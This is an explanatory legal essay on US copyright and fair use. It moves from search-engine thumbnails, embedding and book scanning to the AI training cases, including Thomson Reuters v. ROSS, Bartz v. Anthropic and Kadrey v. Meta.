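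Copyright owners can also still sue for vicarious liability. Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company that had advertised "DMCA Ignored" services, owed the satellite broadcaster Dish $41.85 million under a judgment entered after it failed to appear in court. It asked Judge Barbara Rothstein in Seattle to set the judgment aside because of *Cox*. She refused, partly because a later change in the law does not normally reopen a final judgment, and partly because vicarious liability supported the award anyway. Cox had escaped that claim only because it charged a flat monthly fee. Ochoa expects some courts to find that services funded by advertising do profit directly from infringement, since more users mean more advertising revenue, and Napster lost on much the same reasoning.

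## Search engines, thumbnails and embedded pictures

Napster's servers held a list of songs on other people's computers. A search engine keeps a similar list of web pages and pictures, but its operator has to copy those pages and pictures to compile the list. Copyright owners could therefore accuse search companies of infringing directly, as well as of helping others to infringe.

### What a search engine copies and shows

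In the early 2000s an image search engine worked roughly like this:

1. A program called a crawler visited websites and copied what it found to the company's computers.
2. Software built an index from the copies. Google's software could not recognise pictures, so it matched searches to the text associated with them.
3. The software made a small, low-resolution version of each picture, called a thumbnail, and the company's servers stored it and showed it in search results.
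4. Each thumbnail carried a link to the page the picture came from.
5. When a user clicked, the company's page told the user's browser to fetch the full-size picture from the other website's server and show it in a frame. Lawyers called this in-line linking. Most people now call it embedding.

After the last step, the user sees what looks like a single page from one company, but that company has stored only the thumbnail. Courts came to treat thumbnails and full-size pictures very differently.

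### Thumbnails as pointers

Leslie Kelly photographed the American West and used the pictures to draw people to his website, where he sold books and travel packages. In January 1999 a crawler run by the search company Arriba Soft copied 35 of them. Kelly objected and then sued.

Kelly argued that Arriba had copied whole pictures and added nothing. Judge Nelson (2003), in *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation*, wrote for the Ninth Circuit that an exact copy can be transformative if it serves a different purpose. Kelly's photographs were made to be looked at, while the thumbnails helped people find pictures. Turning a CD into MP3 files would not qualify, because people use both for entertainment. Arriba had to copy each picture whole or users might not recognise it. The thumbnails also blurred when enlarged, so anyone who wanted a good picture still had to go to Kelly's site.

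That last point applies only to the thumbnails. For about six months, clicking one opened the full-size photograph on Arriba's page, surrounded by Arriba's advertising. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2002 that this infringed Kelly's rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Fair Use" on the Internet*. The judges withdrew that opinion in 2003 because neither side had asked the trial judge to rule on the full-size pictures.

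Perfect 10, a company that sold photographs of nude models to subscribers, raised the question again when it sued Google in 2004. Other websites had reposted its pictures without permission, and Google indexed those sites. Perfect 10 had begun sending Google notices in 2001. The trial judge distinguished *Kelly* and ordered Google to stop showing the thumbnails, partly because Perfect 10 had licensed small versions of its pictures for mobile phones.

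In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon* (2007), Judge Ikuta lifted the order for the Ninth Circuit. She wrote that a search engine turns a picture into "a pointer directing a user to a source of information", and that this use might be even more transformative than a parody. Nobody had shown that any user had saved a thumbnail to a phone, so the harm to the market for phone-sized pictures was hypothetical. Similarly, Sony had won the Betamax case partly because the copyright owners could not yet prove a loss.

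### A clipping service that called itself a search engine

Meltwater sold news monitoring to businesses and government agencies for thousands of dollars a year. Its crawlers scanned about 162,000 news sites a day. For each article that matched a subscriber's keywords, Meltwater sent the headline with a link, up to 300 characters of the opening, and about 140 characters around a keyword. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that newspapers own jointly, sued over 33 articles, and Meltwater argued in its defense that it was a search engine.

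In *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc* (2013), Cote, a trial judge in New York, assumed that search engines are transformative but still ruled against Meltwater. A Meltwater employee had recommended telling customers that the excerpts "saves you time so you don't have to read the full article". The law firm Hogan Lovells reported that customers clicked through to the articles 0.08 per cent of the time, compared with about 56 per cent for Google News.

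Unlike a thumbnail of a photograph, the first 300 characters of an Associated Press (AP) news story can be a good substitute for the original, because AP reporters put the main facts first. Meltwater took between 4.5 and 61 per cent of each article, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc*.

AP also sold Meltwater's competitors licences for excerpts, including one for headlines and the first 140 characters. Cote counted Meltwater's refusal to buy a licence as market harm, which raises the circularity problem from the photocopying cases. That problem matters less here because Meltwater also competed with AP for customers. In 2010, both bid for the same contract with the House of Representatives.

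AP and Meltwater settled that July, as Project DISCO's *AP-Meltwater Settlement Dims Prospects for European Ruling on Internet Browsing* reported, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. Courts had extended the thumbnail holding from a small search company to Google after four years, and distinguished it after ten. Meltwater's crawler and index worked much like Google's, but Cote distinguished the earlier cases because of what Meltwater sent its customers and what they did with it.

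### Where the file sits

The full-size pictures in *Perfect 10* raised the question that the judges had put off in *Kelly*. Only the copyright owner may display a work publicly, and Google's frame seemed to do exactly that. Ikuta reasoned from the definitions in the Copyright Act:

- To display a work is to show a copy of it.
- A copy is a material object in which the work is fixed.
- A digital photograph is fixed in the computer that stores it.
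- Google's computers stored the thumbnails but not the full-size pictures, so Google had no copy of those to show.

Google had sent the browser only lines of text giving the picture's address. Under the server test, a website displays a picture only if the picture is stored on its own server. Perfect 10 objected that users would think Google was showing the picture. Ikuta replied that copyright law, unlike trademark law, does not protect owners against consumer confusion.

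The test is easy to apply because it depends on one fact, whose server stores the picture, and the two sides seldom dispute it. A web designer can check it before publishing, and a judge can often dismiss a suit before anyone gathers evidence. The test is also sensible because whoever runs the server controls the picture. If the National Park Service replaced a photograph of Joshua Tree with one of Canyonlands at the same address, every page embedding it would change too.

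The server test is easy to doubt because readers can't see where a picture is stored. Two pages can look identical, but only the one whose owner saved the file infringes. The Act also refers to showing "a copy", and doesn't require that copy to be the defendant's own. And a website that has stored a picture without permission has usually violated the owner's reproduction right already, so the display right adds little. Judge Ikuta answered this last objection by saying that the Act allows the rights to overlap.

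Ikuta expected contributory liability to cover some defendants who avoided direct liability under the server test. In the same opinion, she set out the Ninth Circuit's "simple measures" rule and read *Grokster* as allowing contributory liability without inducement. *Cox* rejected that reading, so a website that passes the server test now faces much less risk of liability than it did in 2007.

### One page in California and New York

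In 2017 a Texas trial judge disagreed with the server test to the extent that it requires possession of a copy. A better-known challenge came in New York in 2018, in *Goldman v. Breitbart*. Justin Goldman's photograph of the American football player Tom Brady had spread on Twitter, and several news outlets embedded tweets containing it in their articles. The trial judge held that this could infringe Goldman's display right even though the picture stayed on Twitter's servers. She pointed out that Google's users had chosen to click on a thumbnail, while the outlets' readers saw the full-colour picture without having to click. She also thought the test had too little basis in the Act. Other New York trial judges rejected the test in 2021 and 2022.

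The Ninth Circuit kept the server test. Alexis Hunley and Matthew Brauer sued Instagram for enabling BuzzFeed News to embed Hunley's photograph of a protest and *Time* to embed Brauer's of Hillary Clinton. Judge Bybee (2023), in *Alexis Hunley v. Instagram, LLC*, rejected the idea that the test covers only search engines, because embedding works the same way on any site. Hunley relied on *Aereo*, where the Supreme Court had given little weight to engineering that viewers could not see. Bybee answered that *Aereo* concerned the right to perform a work, which does not depend on showing a copy. *Perfect 10* bound his panel in any case. He limited the test to embedding "in its current technological format". The lawyers Rosenfeld and Holoszyc-Pimentel (2023) suggested the test might not last, in *"Server Test" Is Reaffirmed (For Now) in Hunley v. Instagram, LLC*.

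Suppose a news site with offices in Los Angeles and New York embeds a photographer's Instagram post without asking her. She can sue in either city. In Los Angeles, the judge must find that the site has not displayed her picture. In Manhattan, the judge may follow *Goldman*, and the site would then need another defence, such as fair use. Because she can choose, a cautious national publisher has to plan for New York. Hunley and Brauer sued Instagram in California and lost, although BuzzFeed and *Time* both have their headquarters in New York.

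The Second Circuit could settle the embedding question for New York, but it left the question open in April 2026 because the defendant in that case had not contested it. The Supreme Court declined to hear a Ninth Circuit embedding case in 2025.

In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, gave a third answer. Emmerich, a Mississippi publisher of local newspapers, had sued the owner of NewsBreak, an app that showed Emmerich's live web pages inside a frame. Judge Higginson (2026), in *Emmerich Newspapers, Incorporated v. Particle Media, Incorporated*, found the server test "on weak statutory footing", because nothing in the Act's definition of "fixed" requires the defendant to possess the copy. He relied instead on the word "transmit", reasoning that Emmerich's server, rather than NewsBreak, sent the articles. NewsBreak was like a switchboard operator, who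 can connect a call only if someone picks up at the other end.

The embedding site won again, but for a different reason. In *Victory*, Gullo and McSherry (2026) welcomed the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had filed a brief supporting NewsBreak. Unlike the server test, Higginson's reasoning requires that the source have permission to show the work and have been able to refuse the request. He did not decide what happens when an owner has no technical means of refusing. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Online Embedders May Like 5th Circ.'s Pivot On Server Test* expected the ruling to put more pressure on owners to block embedding themselves.

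*Perfect 10* would be a harder case under this approach, because the full-size pictures came from websites that had no right to them. Higginson suggested that secondary liability might apply in such a case, but that would be difficult to establish after *Cox*.

The server test faced its first serious challenge after ten years, in Texas. It is still binding in the Ninth Circuit, where judges extended it to social media after 16 years. In the Fifth Circuit, the result has survived without the reasoning, whereas *White-Smith* lost its result in 1909 but kept its reasoning.

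### Answers instead of links

Google's AI Overviews put a written answer above the search results, and the start-up Perplexity built its whole product around such answers. The software looks up relevant web pages and passes their text to a language model, which writes a summary, usually with links to the sources. These companies' own computers copy the text to summarise it, so the server test is little help to them and they need to rely on fair use.

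AI search engines crawl and index pages much as the search engine in *Kelly* did. But Judge Nelson excused the copying in that case because it produced thumbnails that sent people to the photographer's site. A good written answer can make that visit unnecessary, and if it does, the argument for copying whole pages to produce the answer is weaker. Publishers would want evidence like the click-through figures in *Meltwater*.

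Meltwater delivered AP's own sentences, but the companies can reply that a language model can report the same facts in new words, and copyright does not protect facts. If someone learns an election result from a summary instead of visiting a newspaper's site, copyright law does not recognise that alone as a loss. Publishers have to show that the answers copy their expression, or that the copying used to produce the answers is itself unlawful. In November 2025, before either side had presented evidence, a New York trial judge let publishers pursue the first argument against the AI company Cohere. She accepted that a summary might infringe without quoting at length if it followed an article's wording and structure closely enough.

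Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in New York in October 2024, and *The New York Times* followed in December 2025. The Dow Jones complaint cited a Perplexity slogan inviting people to skip the links, which recalls the Meltwater employee's advice. In August 2025 the judge refused to dismiss that suit or move it to California, but did not decide whether the copying was fair. Publishers can cite the Second Circuit's TVEyes decision, which was based on the clips rather than the search function, to challenge Perplexity's answers without challenging its index. Perplexity can cite the same court's approval of Google's searchable index of books.

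Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. The suit relies on antitrust law, so Penske does not have to prove that the summaries copy its expression. Penske alleges that Google requires publishers to supply material for the AI answers if they want to appear in ordinary search results. Higginson assumed that an owner can refuse. Kelly got his websites onto Arriba's list of sites not to crawl and probably lost few visitors, but a magazine that blocks Google's search crawler can disappear from the results that most of its readers use.

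## Scanning books to build a searchable index

Search engines copy web pages that people chose to put online. In 2004 Google also started copying printed books, supplied by libraries including those of Michigan, Harvard, Stanford and Oxford. It scanned the pages, then extracted and indexed the text. By 2015 it had scanned more than 20 million books, most of them nonfiction and out of print, without asking the authors.

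Anyone could search the index for free. Google returned a list of the books containing the search term, the number of times it appeared in each, and up to three extracts per book, called snippets. It also let each library download scans of the books it had supplied, and libraries downloaded at least 2.7 million.

### A settlement the judge refused

The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, and several authors sued Google on 20 September 2005 in a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. After years of negotiation, the two sides proposed a settlement that would have let Google do much more with the scans in return for payments to rights holders. A judge had to approve the settlement because it could bind people who took no part in it. Denny Chin, who had earlier ruled against Cablevision's remote recorder, rejected it on 22 March 2011 because he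 thought it unfair to the absent authors. In 2013 he ruled that Google's copying was fair use, and the authors appealed.

Meanwhile, a group of universities had founded HathiTrust, which pooled their scans in one digital library. By 2014 it had 80 member institutions and more than ten million works. The Guild and other authors sued it in 2011, and that case reached the Second Circuit first.

### Page numbers without text

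HathiTrust let the public search its books but showed only page numbers and the number of matches on each page. In the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), Judge Barrington Parker called this "a quintessentially transformative use". He reasoned that a list of page numbers is nothing like a book, and he saw no evidence that authors write books so that people can search them. HathiTrust had to copy whole books to make their full text searchable.

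The authors argued that they might one day sell licences for searching. This raised the circularity problem from the photocopying cases, and Parker dealt with it more firmly than the *Texaco* judges had. He held that lost licence fees count only when the copy substitutes for the original. Search results do not replace a book, so it did not matter whether libraries would have paid for a licence.

The authors also feared that hackers would steal the scans. HathiTrust showed that it kept its servers in locked racks, that only nine people had keys, and that it encrypted its backup tapes. The authors had almost no evidence to rebut this. Parker still did not rule out a later suit "based on a different record".

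HathiTrust also gave the full text of books to readers whose disabilities prevent them from reading print. The trial judge had called this transformative. Parker disagreed because authors write books to be read, and he compared the copies to unauthorised translations, which also reach new readers without being transformative. He still found the use fair. The House committee's 1976 report and the Betamax opinion had both given copying for blind people as an example of fair use, and the market for editions for the blind was so small that authors commonly gave up their royalties on them.

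### What Google let people read

Google's case was harder, because Google showed some text and was a business. Judge Pierre Leval, who had proposed the transformative use test, wrote for a unanimous panel in the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015). He began by saying that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use". Google had limited the snippets in several ways:

- A snippet was normally an eighth of a page, or about three lines.
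- A search for a given word showed at most three snippets from a book and one from any page. Repeating the search, even on another computer, brought up the same three.
- Google permanently blocked one snippet on each page and one whole page in ten, which together made up about a fifth of the text.
- Dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems had no snippets, because a single one might be all that a reader wanted.
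- Rights holders could remove a book from snippet view by filling in an online form.

The authors' lawyers hired researchers to get around these limits. After weeks of searching the plaintiffs' books, which included Jim Bouton's *Ball Four*, they had recovered less than 16 per cent of each, mostly in scattered fragments.

### Leval's four factors

On the first factor, the purpose of the use, Leval thought Google was providing information about books that nobody could otherwise get. The snippets made the search more useful. Someone looking for books on Einstein's theories can skip one that mentions "Einstein" 39 times if a snippet shows that Einstein is the author's cat. The plaintiffs argued that Google used the project to strengthen its dominance of web search. Leval gave this little weight, since newspapers, book reviews and histories also make money, and Google earned nothing directly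 from book search. He called the remark in the Betamax ruling that commercial uses are presumptively unfair "enormously overstated".

Leval gave little weight to the nature of the books and said he would have reached the same result if they had been novels. On the amount copied, he reasoned that an index of only part of a book cannot reliably show that a word appears nowhere in the book. For the snippets, he considered how much Google let the public read rather than how much it had copied.

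Leval conceded that authors would lose some sales because of snippets. A student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can find the year, 1921, in a snippet and never buy the biography. But the student has taken only a fact, which copyright does not protect. Leval required a "meaningful or significant" effect on the market, and thought few people would spend weeks collecting random scraps of a book they could buy cheaply.

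The authors pointed to the failed settlement as evidence that Google would have paid for its use of the scans. Leval answered that the settlement would have let people read substantial parts of books, so it did not show a market for what Google was doing.

### Conditions on the result

Leval limited the ruling to the service "at least as presently structured by Google". He said that snippets revealing a coherent block of 16 per cent of a book would raise "a very different question", and that the authors' claim "would be strong" if Google had made its scans available to the public.

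He also treated security as a condition of fair use. A company that carelessly exposed whole books to theft might lose that defence, even if it had copied them for a good purpose. Google won this point because it kept the scans on computers isolated from the internet, and the authors' own expert had praised its security.

Google's contracts required the libraries to obey copyright law, and nobody had shown that they were misusing their copies. Leval added that Google could become liable if it knew of or encouraged such misuse. Since *Cox*, knowledge alone would probably not make Google liable.

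The Authors Guild's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case and described the libraries' copies as Google's payment for the books. The justices declined in April 2016, so the Second Circuit's ruling binds only courts in that circuit. It has still had a lasting practical effect. HathiTrust (2023) put its collection at over 18 million items in a court brief.

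### What *Warhol* changed

Andy Warhol based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Warhol Foundation later licensed the portrait, *Orange Prince*, to the magazine publisher Condé Nast for the cover of a tribute to Prince. Goldsmith's photograph could have served the same purpose. In *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith.

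Since the 2 Live Crew case, defendants had argued that adding a new meaning made a use transformative. The law firm Goodwin (2023) explained that this is no longer enough. If a commercial use has the same purpose as the original, the copier needs some other "compelling justification". In the Warhol case, the justices considered only the magazine licence and did not decide whether Warhol had infringed by making the portrait. Courts must therefore examine each use separately, and the same picture may be lawful in one setting but not in another.

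Lawyers disagreed about how much the ruling had changed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) stressed that the majority had reaffirmed the 2 Live Crew ruling and a 2021 decision in Google's favour over software code. Ochoa (2023), in *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use*, noted that Justice Sotomayor, who wrote the majority opinion, had repeatedly called the ruling narrow, but he still expected it to be "enormously consequential".

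*Warhol* probably matters less for companies that index books than for artists, because indexers defend their copying by its new purpose rather than a new meaning. But the ruling made a new purpose count for less. Sotomayor wrote that "most copying has some further purpose", so a court has to ask how different the purpose is and whether it justifies the copying.

Google Books would probably still win today. Searching for a book is a very different purpose from reading it, and Leval had already written that a copier "must have justification for the taking". But a court would now have to consider the snippets separately, and they are harder to defend because they let people read some of the author's text.

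Parker's reasoning in the HathiTrust case has held up less well. He wrote that harm from a transformative use never counts, because such a use by definition does not replace the original. That is hard to defend if some uses are more transformative than others. Leval had already moved away from this view in 2015, when he wrote that copying with a valuable new purpose might still produce a competing substitute.

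### Lending the whole scan

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit, began lending scanned books online in 2011. Its rule was to lend no more digital copies of a book at a time than it had printed copies in storage, an approach called controlled digital lending. In 2018 it began counting copies held by partner libraries too. From March to June 2020, while the pandemic kept libraries closed, it dropped this rule and let up to 10,000 people borrow the same book at once. On 1 June, four publishers sued over 127 books.

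The Internet Archive hosted 3.2 million scans of copyrighted books and made about 70,000 loans a day, according to the Second Circuit's *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024). Like Google, it scanned whole printed books, but it let people read them from beginning to end. Judge Beth Robinson held that this had the same purpose as the originals, and distinguished the HathiTrust and Google rulings because the scans in those cases stayed hidden. She also cited the Google opinion's remark that an e-book made from a novel is a standard example of a derivative work, which needs the owner's permission.

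The Archive compared its lending to recording television on a Betamax to watch later. Robinson replied that the publishers, unlike the broadcasters, had never offered their work for free. The publishers were also already selling e-book licences to libraries. The Archive had promoted its service to libraries with the slogan "You Don't Have to Buy it Again!"

Neither side could measure the harm well. The Archive's experts found that library e-book loans and one publisher's sales fell after the emergency lending ended, when they would have expected a rise if the Archive had been taking customers. The Second Circuit was unconvinced because lockdowns were ending at the same time. The publishers offered no figures of their own, but the judges held that the Archive had to prove the absence of harm. In the Betamax case, the burden had fallen on the studios because the use was noncommercial. The judges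 agreed that the Archive's lending was also noncommercial, but the Archive still lost for lack of proof.

The ruling covers only books commercially available in electronic form, so it does not directly decide whether a library may lend scans of books without an e-book edition. Boston College's *Appeals Court Rules in Internet Archive Controlled Digital Lending Case* nonetheless called the outlook for large-scale controlled lending "bleak". The Archive did not appeal to the Supreme Court.

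Courts have declined at least twice to extend the Google Books holding, in 2018 to TVEyes's ten-minute clips and in 2024 to whole books. Neither decision depended on the scanning or recording technology.

### Two readings of Google Books

The narrow reading allows a company to copy whole books to build a search tool that gives information about them, provided it shows little of the text and keeps the copies secure. The broad reading allows the copying of whole works as long as nothing that reaches the public substitutes for them.

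The narrow reading fits Leval's caution and the facts he relied on. Later judges have also tended to describe the two rulings this way. Go Syfert's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*, which tracks citations of the case, reports that the Tenth Circuit cited the ruling in 2026 as being about a search tool that generally did not reproduce the books' text.

Supporters of the broad reading can point to Leval's statement that what matters is how much text the public sees, and to Parker's refusal to count licence fees unless the copy is a substitute. They can also cite earlier rulings that approved copying whole works, including for thumbnails and for a database of student essays used to detect plagiarism.

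HathiTrust made a related argument in its 2023 brief in the Internet Archive case, which supported neither side. The trial judge had treated the HathiTrust and Google rulings as marking the limits of fair use, but HathiTrust replied that both uses were well within those limits. Its argument is logically sound, because a ruling that one use is lawful does not make every other use unlawful. Under this narrow reading, a company knows what it can safely do, and courts weigh the four factors afresh for other uses.

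The difference matters most for machines whose output is neither a search result nor a copy:

| New technology | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Software that stores essays and checks later ones for copying | Probably protected, since it gives information about the essays | Protected |
| A service that lends complete scans | Not protected | Not protected |
| A tool that answers questions about a book in new words | Uncertain, and less likely as the answers grow longer | Protected if the answers give facts and not the author's expression |
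| A model trained on books that writes new ones | The case gives little help | Protected unless its output substitutes for the books it copied |

The broad reading also depends on what "substitute" means. Leval meant a substitute for the author's protected expression, so a new novel that takes sales from an older one without copying its wording, plot or characters would not count. An author whose income falls may find that distinction unconvincing, and judges in the AI training cases have disagreed about whether to follow it.

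Neither reading explains all of the HathiTrust ruling, which also let readers with print disabilities receive whole books simply to read them. Parker allowed this because Congress had endorsed such copying and publishers were hardly serving those readers. A company with a new technology could make a similar argument if it served people the market ignored, but it would probably need comparable support from Congress.

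## How the old rulings fared in AI training cases

To train an AI model, a company copies a large collection of text or pictures. Software then adjusts the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, until the model does its task well on that material. A company without a licence for the copies usually has to argue fair use, and the Copyright Act contains nothing about training or anything like it. Developers therefore argue that earlier rulings cover them, especially those on book scanning and copying software. By late 2026 lawyers were arguing mainly over three decisions. Two judges in San Francisco had ruled for AI developers in June 2025, and an appeals court in Philadelphia had ruled against a developer in September 2026.

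### A search tool that wrote nothing

Thomson Reuters sells access to judges' opinions through Westlaw, its legal research service. Nobody owns the opinions, but Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. Each headnote links to the passage it summarises.

Three computer science students from Toronto founded ROSS Intelligence to build a rival. A lawyer would type a question in plain English, and the software would return passages from a database of about ten million opinions, without writing anything of its own. Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, so ROSS hired LegalEase to produce training material.

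LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions. Each passage was graded on a scale from "great" to "irrelevant". LegalEase's writers took thousands of the questions from Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw linked to the same headnote. ROSS's software learned from the memos which passages answer which questions.

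Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS shut down the next year, citing the cost of the suit. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, was an appeals judge filling in at the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. In 2023 he left fair use to a jury. He postponed the trial two days before it was due to start, and in February 2025 he decided that no jury was needed, explaining that he had "studied the case materials more closely". He compared a batch of 2,830 headnotes with LegalEase's questions and with the opinions themselves. He found that for 2,243 headnotes, the question was so close to the headnote, and so far from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He held that ROSS had infringed those headnotes and that its use was not fair.

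The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, affirmed on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS had presented the case as one about the future of legal AI, but Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's, to compete with Westlaw. It had advertised its service against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms had switched.

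### Why Google Books did not help ROSS

ROSS's best argument was that its customers never saw a headnote. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's factor-by-factor account of the opinion, reports that the judges gave this little weight. Westlaw and ROSS both used headnotes to help people find the law, and the judges called ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best".

They distinguished Google Books on the same basis. Google had copied books to build a search tool, which is different from a book and might lead someone to buy one, whereas ROSS had copied parts of a search tool to build another and win over Westlaw's customers.

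ROSS also relied on rulings about software. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit let the game company Accolade copy Sega's programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In 2021 the Supreme Court let Google reuse part of Oracle's Java code so that programmers could write for Android phones with commands they already knew. The Third Circuit read these cases as allowing copying that was needed to reach the parts of a program that copyright does not protect. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the judges wrote. ROSS could have written its own questions from ten million free opinions, but had used headnotes because they were quicker.

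ROSS did slightly better on the nature of the work, since headnotes are published and mostly factual. On the amount taken, ROSS pointed out that it had used a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the judges treated each headnote as a complete work.

The result counts against the broad reading of Google Books, under which only what reaches the public matters. ROSS's customers received passages from public judicial opinions and nothing that substituted for the headnotes' protected expression. ROSS still lost because its service served the same purpose as the headnotes, even though it didn't contain them. A developer sued in the Third Circuit can't now rely only on its model never reproducing the training material, at least if its product competes with the source.

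That condition limits the ruling a good deal. A novelist's books and a general chatbot do not share a purpose the way two legal search tools do. But a chatbot that answers questions about yesterday's news is closer in purpose to a newspaper, so a publisher could make a stronger argument against it using the ROSS reasoning.

Five months earlier, the Third Circuit had ruled the other way on a different research platform, UpCodes. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports that the judges thought UpCodes likely to succeed with its fair use defence. UpCodes puts building codes online, including privately written standards that have become part of the International Building Code, which many states and cities have adopted as law. It was therefore copying rules that people have to obey, while ROSS was copying a company's notes on law that anyone could already read for free.

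### Substitution or licences?

Accounts of the ruling differ on the fourth factor, harm to the market. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, says training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. Brinsa says Thomson Reuters won this factor because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw.

Mills reads the Third Circuit's ruling as extending *Texaco*, the 1994 photocopying decision that counted lost licence fees as harm, to AI training data. On that reading, any publisher that sells training licences, or soon might, could use the ruling against any developer. Brinsa reads it more narrowly, as helping only owners whose own product the AI replaces.

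The evidence favours Brinsa. Montgomery-Reeves's summary of the holding at the start of the opinion mentions direct competition and a similar purpose, but not licences. A brief filed a month later also supports Brinsa. In it, the Copyright Alliance (2026), a trade group for copyright owners, argued in a suit against OpenAI that lost licence fees for AI training count as harm. A new appellate ruling to that effect would have helped its argument, but it cited *Texaco* and the Michigan copyshop case for the point, and the ROSS decision only in its argument about purpose.

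Mills may have been thinking of the trial ruling, which gave both reasons. Bibas found that ROSS "meant to compete with Westlaw by developing a market substitute", and added that the effect on a potential market for AI training data "is enough". In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, a criticism of that ruling, the law professor Sag (2025) conceded that the first reason was not entirely unreasonable. The second has the circularity problem seen in the photocopying cases.

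### The objections

Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for writers who want their work to circulate widely, had backed ROSS. Its *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) criticised the trial ruling and noted that the case's facts differed significantly from those of the many other pending AI suits. After the appeal, its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the judges had got "merger" wrong and harmed fair use.

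Under the merger rule, copyright does not protect an expression if there are only a few ways to express the idea, since protecting the words would in effect protect the idea too. The rule could plausibly apply to headnotes, because Thomson Reuters tells its editors to keep each one to 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's language, and there are only so many ways to state a legal rule briefly and accurately. The judges thought that choosing which points matter and how to put them took enough creativity. Bibas's method gives them some support, because he had kept only headnotes that did not closely match the opinions, so there was at least one other way to put each point. But merger can apply even when there are a few ways, so this does not fully answer the objection.

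Copyright owners drew the opposite lesson. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, wrote for the Copyright Alliance that the decision threatens companies whose models do produce text and pictures. The opinion gives his argument some support, because the judges asked what ROSS's finished product was for and treated training as a step toward it. That approach doesn't depend on whether the product generates text. It is much harder to guess what the judges would have said about a product with thousands of purposes, trained on millions of unrelated works. Brinsa expects the method to spread but warns that anyone who treats the decision as a ruling on ChatGPT "is reading something that isn't there".

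The appeal also came before the trial court had finished the case. Bibas's ruling covered 2,243 headnotes, but Thomson Reuters had also claimed infringement of other headnotes and interference with its contracts.

### Two judges in San Francisco

The two June 2025 rulings concerned models that generate text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Three authors sued in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but they did not claim that Claude had given anyone a copy of their books.

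Judge William Alsup considered each use separately. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair. Scanning the purchased books was also fair, since each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for and destroyed. Keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025), even if Anthropic later trained models on some of them.

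Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on a suit by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models. Meta had also taken books from pirate sites. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative. Both developers won on training, although PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) describes the rulings as opposite. The judges disagreed about what counts as market harm.

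The authors in both cases feared that people would use the models to produce floods of competing books. Alsup thought this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing books. He reasoned that copyright encourages new works and does not shield authors from competition, citing the Sega decision because Accolade's games had competed with Sega's.

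Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren was poor, because teaching a child to write does not let one person produce an enormous number of rival books with almost no effort. If a model floods the market for the books it learned from, he reasoned, the developer should often lose, even if no new book copies a sentence from an old one. This theory is called market dilution. But the thirteen authors had barely raised it and offered no real evidence for it, so he ruled for Meta. He stressed that the decision affected only those thirteen people and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

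Alsup's position follows more naturally from Google Books than Chhabria's does, because Leval had disregarded sales lost when a snippet gave away a fact. If copyright protects only expression, it is odd to count sales lost to a book that copies none of it. Chhabria replied that no earlier court had faced a use that was both so transformative and so able to flood the market with competing works. Search indexes and thumbnails can't write books, so Leval had no reason to consider that kind of competition.

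The statute's wording supports Chhabria's theory, because the fourth factor covers the effect of the use on the market for the work or its value, without specifying how that effect must come about. But it is hard to say where the theory stops. A textbook on plotting thrillers also helps people write competing thrillers, and hardly anyone would hold its author responsible for them because he quoted a few existing ones. Chhabria would have to say that scale makes the difference, and judges would then need evidence of how much difference it makes.

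Getting that evidence is a practical problem, much as it was for the studios in the Betamax case. Later plaintiffs may do better, since they can bring figures on how many AI-written books are on sale in a genre and how its authors' income has changed.

Unlike Bibas, both judges refused to count the licence fees that authors might have charged for training. Chhabria gave the circularity argument as his reason.

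### What the $1.5 billion paid for

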